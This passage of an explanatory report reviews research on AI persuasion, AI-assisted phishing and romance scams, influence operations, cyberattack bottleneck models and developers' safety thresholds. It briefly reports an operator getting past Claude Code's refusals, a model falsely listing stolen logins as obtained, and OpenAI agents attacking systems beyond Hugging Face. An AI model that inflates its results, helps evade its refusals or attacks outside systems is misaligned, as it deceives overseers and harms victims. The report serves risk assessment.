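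So once someone was listening, tailoring the argument to that person made little difference. Information about an audience may be more useful for deciding whom to approach, but these experiments couldn't test that because the researchers had already chosen the participants and the issues.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, though not necessarily true ones. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But deliberate falsehoods didn't seem to help. Telling another model to use made-up information increased its share of inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive.

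A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with the top performers from a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters, and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for preparation time, and could earn bonuses for doing well. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

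| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Much of the lead came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage may therefore be smaller in conversations where people won't read long messages.

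Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A score taken right after a conversation may be a fair guide to a vote the next day but greatly overstates the effect on a vote the following year.

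### Changing what people do

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether effects on belief predict effects on behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The conversations increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

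The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

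With so few conditions, these correlations are imprecise. Pooling them gives a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.5, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, with only 7.5 points between the best and the worst. As with the smart contract benchmarks, rankings are hard to predict when scores are close together.

Still, a plausible reason for the weak relationship is that the two effects occurred mainly in different people. Opinions changed most among those who had not supported the petition, while signatures increased most among those who had. A campaign that wants signatures can therefore look for people who already agree instead of trying to change beliefs. Multiplying the share of people whose beliefs change by the share of believers who act would miss these signatures.

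Persuasion can lead people to act before its effect fades. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while one with a professional canvasser increased it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This may not matter much to a fundraiser or a fraudster, because the first payment has already been made.

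### Getting people to listen

The researchers in all these experiments paid people to take part, but a real campaign has to find its own audience. Chen and colleagues therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it, and argue that most research on AI persuasion covers only acceptance.

Two survey experiments with 10,417 people first measured acceptance. Chatbots based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed people's opinions roughly as much as persuasive videos did, including real campaign advertisements. The researchers then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering $1 to anyone who talked to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw this offer, 73 wrote the chatbot at least two messages.

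That is a response rate of 0.9%. If each conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points, as Chen and colleagues assume, the chance that showing someone the advertisement will persuade them is

0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00044,

or about one in 2,300. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would double this chance, and so would an advertisement that attracted twice as many people. But there is much more room for improvement in the response rate. It could in theory rise more than a hundredfold, while even the 15.9-point maximum estimated in the 2025 experiments, measured immediately after the conversation, is only about three times the assumed effect.

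Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) makes this argument about digital content in general. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements on YouTube. This comparison depends heavily on an assumption that favours chatbots. Twelve experts had estimated how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% for videos but assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect. With the median estimate, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and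 chatbots would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

The low response rate is a more secure finding because it comes from people's actual behaviour. But it applies to a chatbot that has to attract strangers, and many people already talk to chatbots. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. By 2026, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics.

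A personal assistant or AI companion already has its user's attention. Suppose an assistant with 100 million users discussed a political issue with each of them once. If these conversations shifted support by five percentage points, the assistant would persuade five million people. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade only 57,000. The five million figure is an extreme upper limit, since many users would change the subject and some would stop using the assistant.

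This kind of access belongs mainly to the company that runs the assistant. An outside campaign would still have to attract its own audience or influence what the assistant tells people. The spread of personal AI could therefore remove the exposure problem for a few companies but not for most others. Campaigns also have other ways to start conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

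Regular contact might also stop the effects from fading, or make them build up. None of these experiments tested repeated conversations over months, so it remains unknown how much an assistant could change its users' beliefs over a year.

### Phishing

Fraud has a clearer outcome than political persuasion, and some studies of it cover several stages. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested both the research on the target and the target's response to the email. An AI tool searched for public information about participants and produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases. It found the right person but little useful information in 8%, and described the wrong person in 4%.

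The 101 participants had signed up for a study of targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. The table compares the results with those of an earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023).

| Type of email | Clicked the link, 2023 | Clicked the link, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19–28% | 12% |
| Human expert method | 69–79% | 54% |
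| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI combined with human expertise | 43–81% | 56% |

In 2023, AI emails got about half as many clicks as those made with the expert method, but in 2024 they got as many. The click rates for generic and expert emails were lower in 2024, so the participants or the emails must have differed between the studies. Each group in 2024 had only about 25 people, so the true rate for AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

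The accurate profiles did not clearly lead to more clicks. The human experts sent one email to their whole group, knowing little about its members except that they were students and researchers, and it did as well as AI emails written for each person. About 40% of the survey responses in the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email. But Heiding and colleagues did not test AI emails written without the profiles, so it is unclear how much researching each target helped. They expect a single email to work less well on a more varied audience.

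The clearest benefit of AI was its lower cost. Researching a person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI tool did both for about four cents. An attacker could therefore afford to contact many more people.

The click rates depend on both whether participants saw the email and whether it persuaded them. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked the link or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email. The study also did not measure how many people would have gone on to enter a password or send money after clicking.

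### Trust in romance scams

Romance scams take much longer. The fraudsters contact many people, spend weeks building trust with the most promising ones, and then press them to put money into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who were victims of human trafficking. In one organisation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting people and building trust. The other 13% included managers, money launderers, technical staff and the senior people who took the money.

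All 34 insiders interviewed about AI said they used language models every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages, which sped up the stages that used the most labour. No interviewee described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models, and the organisations had people take the money because they considered that stage too important to leave to a machine.

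Gressel and colleagues then tested the trust-building stage in a controlled study. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with a human and an AI agent, believing that both were human. The volunteers trusted the AI more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

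These percentages represent about ten and four people. Every volunteer talked to both partners, so the significance of the difference depends on how many complied with both requests. The difference is significant under an exact test only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. The partners also recommended different kinds of app, and the human partners were university employees with six hours of training rather than experienced fraudsters.

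Even so, the volunteers' preference for the AI is relevant to exposure. The researchers asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, but the volunteers wrote far more to the AI. This suggests that an AI companion could hold people's attention once they have started talking to it. The study could not show how many strangers would reply to a first message, or how many people who install a free app would hand over their savings.

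These conversations would be hard to identify from the text alone. Commercial safety filters flagged none of them, probably because friendly and supportive messages look harmless. A test that scores persuasion attempts could have the same difficulty when the persuader spends several days building trust before asking for anything.

### Where real campaigns stall

Influence operations are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion, usually by people who hide their identities. *Phase-Based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides them into ten phases. Hutchins had also worked on the original kill chain for computer intrusions. Operators first acquire and disguise accounts and other assets, then gather information, make plans, and test and evade a platform's defences. Later phases include posting to anyone who might be watching, targeting particular audiences,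 taking over other people's accounts, and keeping the operation going after someone exposes it. An operation may skip some phases.

An operation can complete every phase without persuading anybody, because none of the phases requires a change in what the audience believes. Nimmo and Hutchins wrote for investigators, who can observe accounts and posts but cannot directly measure their effect on opinion.

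OpenAI's reports on the misuse of its models illustrate the difference. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) describes five operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used the company's models for tasks such as writing articles and comments. Using the models did not appear to have meaningfully increased the operations' audience or engagement. In August 2024, OpenAI reported on Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write social media comments and articles for websites posing as news outlets. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI identified got few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign that people were sharing the articles there.

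In these operations, AI helped produce material, the easiest stage to automate, but most of them seem to have stalled at exposure, with few people seeing the material. Many shares would have shown that a message was reaching people, but not how many of them believed it. The cases date from 2024 and may be unrepresentative, because OpenAI can report only the operations it detects.

OpenAI now relies on this kind of investigation instead of a capability threshold for persuasion. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safety testing before release. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, included results on harmful manipulation in its safety report for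 Gemini 3 Pro.

The evidence on exposure gives some support to OpenAI's approach. A laboratory score for persuasiveness is a poor guide to how many people a campaign will reach, while an investigator can often see how far its posts have spread. But investigations can find misuse only after a model's release, and they work best when the operators use the company's own service. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues increased the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine by selecting the most promising of several possible replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with such a model can run it on their own computers, where OpenAI's investigators can't see it.

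## Which stage limits real attackers, and what counts as uplift

Most of the tests described so far show where AI models fail, or where volunteers using them fail. Real attackers may get stuck at other stages, and a model changes what they can achieve only if it helps them at the stage where they are stuck.

An attacker's bottleneck is the stage whose improvement would most increase the success of the whole attack. Evaluators can look for it by improving each stage in turn while leaving the others as they are. EVMbench made this kind of comparison for AI agents by giving them hints, but the result for a human attacker depends on that person's skills and on the target.

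### One model, two attackers

Suppose a novice attacks a small company with weak defences and an expert attacks a bank. All the numbers are invented.

| | Novice, small company | Expert, bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of carrying out the attack with a known flaw | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of completing the whole attack | 6% | 18% |
| The same, if discovery never failed | 60% | 20% |
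| The same, if execution never failed | 10% | 90% |

The novice is limited by discovery and the expert by execution. If both use an AI model that finds a flaw 95% of the time but does nothing else, the novice's chance of completing the attack rises from 6% to 57%, while the expert's rises only from 18% to 19%. An evaluator who knew only the model's discovery score could not predict this difference.

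A ratio can mislead too. If the novice targeted the bank instead, with a 1% chance of carrying out the attack, the model would raise the overall chance of success from 0.1% to 0.95%. That is the same 9.5-fold uplift as before, but the attack would still fail more than 99% of the time.

Besides higher success rates, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) counts increases in the number of attacks and in the size or strength of the victims an attacker can take on as uplift. AI may also save an expert a lot of time without raising their success rate. In the 2024 phishing study, for example, AI emails did no better than an expert's, but they cost only about four cents each to research and write.

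The size of the uplift also depends on what the evaluator compares the model with. OpenAI's threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so a new model can reach it without being more helpful than one that people can already download. Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, which was already available. That comparison shows what one more release would add, but it could miss a large total increase from a series of releases that each add little.

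### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* looks for bottlenecks by estimating costs. It argues that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make stages cheap that used to take months of work or rare expertise. The method has four steps:

1. Choose typical attacks. The researchers analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and settled on seven attack chains. These include phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and flooding a service with traffic.
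2. Find the stages of each chain that cost attackers the most.
3. Choose tests of the skills needed at those stages.
4. Run the tests and judge how much the model could lower the cost of each stage.

For the second step, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 or later, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

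| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Preparation was therefore more expensive than breaking in. But the kill chain has no separate phase for finding a flaw, so the cost of finding one is probably included with other costs under reconnaissance or weaponization. The table can't show whether discovery or exploit development costs more.

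The estimates also describe experts. A phase that takes a Google specialist one day looks cheap, even if a novice could never complete it.

The most AI can save in any one phase is that phase's share of the total cost. If AI made weaponization free, 64% of the average cost would remain, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Google DeepMind's own safety framework of February 2025 set one threshold for cyber risk at a tenfold reduction in the overall cost of high-impact attacks. A reduction that large is impossible while any phase that accounts for more than 10% of the cost stays as expensive as before.

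The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

The model's success rate was 40% on operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not yet give them breakthrough abilities. They also thought evaluators paid too much attention to exploitation and too little to reconnaissance, evasion and staying inside a network.

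Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from December 2024, and the pattern has since reversed. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but 52% on evading detection. The challenges probably differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gain as large as 6% to 100%. A list of the stages at which AI helps can be out of date within two years.

The paper proposes measuring how much AI reduces costs, but its tests measure success rates. Its estimates of savings at each phase are judgements based on those rates. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges does not necessarily reduce the cost of malware by 30%, because the saving depends on how long an attacker needs to check the output and what happens when it is wrong.

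Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* examines what limits the number of attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. The limit may be a stage that gets harder with repetition, such as finding more companies that would pay a ransom, or the risk of provoking the police. On this view, better AI will greatly increase the number of attacks only if it helps with every limiting stage, the attacks do not provoke a strong response, and defenders gain less from AI than attackers do.

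The institute says Google DeepMind's work is much more detailed than its own, but points out that DeepMind's framework leaves out both the balance between attackers and defenders and skills such as money laundering. A better tool for finding flaws would change very little for a ransomware group that already breaks into more companies than it can negotiate with.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

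Google DeepMind's method identifies stages but does not estimate the total harm. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tries to do that. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI and other organisations built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model uses the formula

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

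The chance of success is a product of probabilities, one for each ATT&CK tactic the attack requires. Murray and colleagues first estimated every number for a world without useful AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmarks were BountyBench and Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges.

No data connect a benchmark score to the chance that a criminal completes a given step, so the answers came from expert judgement. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. The exercise covered only one of the nine scenarios, in which a fairly capable criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the work, reports that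 the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. On the scenario that both the human and simulated experts assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

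Multiplying the factors makes such disagreements larger. An expert who overestimates each of the four by 50% gets a harm estimate about five times too high.

The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so part of the reduction is an artefact of the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

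SaferAI also used the ransomware model to look for bottlenecks. It measured each tactic's share of the difficulty of the whole attack, which in plain notation is

share = ln(1/*p*) / Σ ln(1/*p*),

where *p* is the chance of completing the tactic after completing the ones before it. In an attack with two tactics, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance, the harder tactic accounts for 77% of the difficulty.

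The experts estimated that, without AI, attackers would find it harder to gain higher access rights on a machine than to move between machines, but that the AI of late 2025 reversed this order. When AI makes the hardest step easier, another step can become the main obstacle, and a second model with the same strengths would then add less.

These results depend on how well the benchmarks match the steps, and the match is sometimes poor. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, for example, but the researchers had to use one of them for those steps. They also used Codex CLI's 12.5% on Detect, rather than its 47.5% on Exploit, as the BountyBench score for current AI. A ransomware group that uses published flaws has a description to work from, as in Exploit, so the lower score may understate how much AI could help it.

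In the discussion below SaferAI's summary, a critic argued that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. Attackers work harder when attacks are profitable, and defenders spend more when losses rise, but the formula includes neither effect. SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and can see where they disagree by using a detailed model. The team has not yet compared the two approaches or checked its models against real incidents, so for now the models are more useful for locating disagreements than for predicting harm.

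*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar effort for bioterrorism. Righetti (2025) combined historical studies, expert judgement and forecasts to convert the results of capability tests into a probability of attack and an estimate of damage. Bioterrorist attacks have been far rarer than cyberattacks, so there are far fewer past cases to compare such an estimate with.

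### More disclosed flaws, but no faster attacks

Researchers can use public records to check whether better discovery has led to faster attacks. Lbath and colleagues examined the CVE List, the main public register of software flaws. The list gained 39,638 records between January and October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Where the researchers could date the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

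AI probably contributed to this increase, but the records don't show how much. Between 2.4% and 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter name an AI system as the finder. These shares are minimums, because most records don't name any tool.

Lbath and colleagues tracked attacks using a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which lists a flaw once there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of the listed flaws were in the catalogue on or before the day they were published, with no upward or downward trend.

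Demonstrations had suggested that attacks would speed up. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from public fixes. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information public at the time of each release.

Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled a larger number of more severe flaws without falling behind, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogue captures. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

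The evidence on defenders is mixed. In a sample of 1,417 disclosures to software companies, the median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. But open-source maintainers and other outside recipients had fixed the flaws in only 5% to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk. Even when a fix exists, many organisations do not install it. The telecommunications company Verizon reported that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

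The catalogue has limits that make the steady median less reassuring:

- It contains only attacks that someone detected and reported.
- It records when CISA listed a flaw, which may be well after the first attack.
- The calculation covers only flaws listed within 90 days of publication, and for 2026 it includes only those published by mid-July.
- A median of two to five days cannot fall much further.
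- The median measures speed and says nothing about volume. If attackers exploited twice as many flaws at the same pace, it would not change.

The security company Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused that part. The fall suggests that many attackers were already fast at turning a known flaw into an attack, and that a model that sped up this step would save them only a few days.

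### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which its own model reportedly handled most tasks from reconnaissance to data theft. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS, calls it one of the first confirmed cases of its kind.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and decided which data to take. The group broke into a small number of its about 30 targets. The model's output sometimes listed login details as obtained when they did not work, so people had to check the results.

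People did more of the work in the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. According to CSIS, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to refine exploits faster and to examine hundreds of servers automatically. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator got past the refusals and began attacking live systems within 40 minutes. AI let the operator work at the scale of a team, but the operator already knew how to break into a network and directed every stage of the attack.

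This fits the security company CrowdStrike's assessment, cited by CSIS, that attackers with moderate resources are likely to benefit most from AI. They know enough to check what a model produces but used to lack the staff to work quickly or on a large scale. Leading state groups could already do most of what AI offers. Unskilled criminals often miss errors in AI-written code, much as novices in the large laboratory trial missed bad advice about cloning. In the example of the novice and the small company, the novice gained so much because the numbers were based on the assumption that anyone could use a flaw once the model had found it.

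Many attackers do not need to find a software flaw. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware and that many attackers got in with stolen or leaked login details. An AI model that is better at finding flaws would help these attackers less than one that improves their phishing or helps them move through a network faster.

Later events have weakened CSIS's conclusion in spring 2026 that autonomous attacks were still "largely aspirational". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also attacked other outside systems, using previously unknown flaws they had found themselves. Lbath and colleagues also cite a September report by Gambit Security about an ongoing criminal campaign in which autonomous agents were breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target.

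At $25 per attempt, an attacker can afford to fail often. If one attempt in 100 led to a theft, each success would cost $2,500, which could still be profitable. The bottleneck may then be the human work of choosing what to steal and turning it into money. Even so, Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of all intrusions to AI agents.

### What the safety thresholds name

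The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for the stages where an attacker would need AI help or gain a significant advantage from it. Developers mostly state the thresholds in their safety frameworks as outcomes, not stages. The table paraphrases the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic issued a new version in February 2026.

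| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | Remove obstacles to large-scale operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | Find flaws and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a goal alone |
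| Google DeepMind, cyber | Cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, or fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| OpenAI, biology, "High" | Give novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, biology, "Critical" | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help |
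| Google DeepMind, biology | Substantially increase the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties |
| Anthropic, biology | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and to use them |

None of these thresholds is about discovery alone. OpenAI's cyber thresholds mention finding flaws, but always together with exploiting them. A model that found thousands of flaws but could exploit none would not meet OpenAI's thresholds, even though its users could pass the flaws to people able to exploit them.

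Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and treated them as a risk to investigate. Even so, the company restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what the model could do.

Developers can test nearly everything that their cyber thresholds cover, as OpenAI did before it rated Astra "Critical". Their biology thresholds describe people creating real weapons, which nobody can safely or legally test. Developers have to infer whether a model meets those thresholds from tests of knowledge, written plans and a few laboratory trials with harmless materials. Most of the evidence is therefore about discovery, even though the biology thresholds are about execution.

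SaferAI objects to capability thresholds in general. It thinks phrases such as "meaningful" assistance are vague enough for a company to reinterpret when they become inconvenient. It would prefer limits on expected harm, as in nuclear safety, where US regulators set a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. But estimates of harm from AI can differ by a factor of ten depending on who makes them, so such a limit would also leave plenty of room for interpretation.

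### Acting early or waiting for proof

In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) urged policymakers to treat Mythos Preview and the trend behind it as a national security risk that required urgent action. CSIS, by contrast, wanted policymakers to concentrate on faster versions of familiar attacks and warned against building policy around speculative worst cases.

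The pace of progress is a reason to act early. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI cut its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double from eight months to 4.7, only three months after making the earlier estimate. During a year's delay, the length of task that a model can complete would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one.

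Some mistakes are also permanent, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but not one that people have downloaded. GLM-5.3 appeared four months after Mythos Preview became available to selected partners. In Anthropic's tests on browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Restricting a leading model may therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare, and they would lose that time if they waited for a rise in recorded attacks.

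Acting too early also does harm. Withholding a model keeps it from people who would use it to repair flaws, and defenders seem to have benefited most from AI discovery so far. Companies and projects disclosed 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software in 2026 as in 2025, while outside organisations disclosed 1.6 times as many. A false alarm can draw money away from basic protections, such as stronger login checks, that would stop many ordinary attacks.

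A more expensive precaution needs stronger evidence to justify it. Suppose a model might enable attacks that would cause $1 billion in damage, and a precaution would prevent all of it. If the precaution costs $10 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of those attacks is above 1%. If it costs $500 million, the chance has to be above 50%. A sharp rise in discovery scores can easily justify the first kind of precaution, such as scanning important software and repairing it sooner. It is much weaker support for the second kind, such as keeping a useful model off the market for a year.

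For cyberattacks, developers can test execution themselves, so they rarely have to choose between acting on a discovery score and waiting for a real attack. Astra's browser attack took less than two days, so a developer that sees a jump in discovery can test exploitation before making an expensive decision. Public records would take much longer to appear and might still not show whether AI was responsible.

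Biology offers no such shortcut because laboratory trials are slow. A developer that insists on evidence of execution before adding safeguards will release several models before it gets results, which will be for a model it has already replaced. Acting on tests of knowledge is therefore more reasonable in biology, at least for safeguards that block a narrow set of dangerous requests and leave most scientific work unaffected. A false alarm would then mainly mean that some legitimate researchers get refusals, and a developer can reduce these by giving verified researchers broader access.
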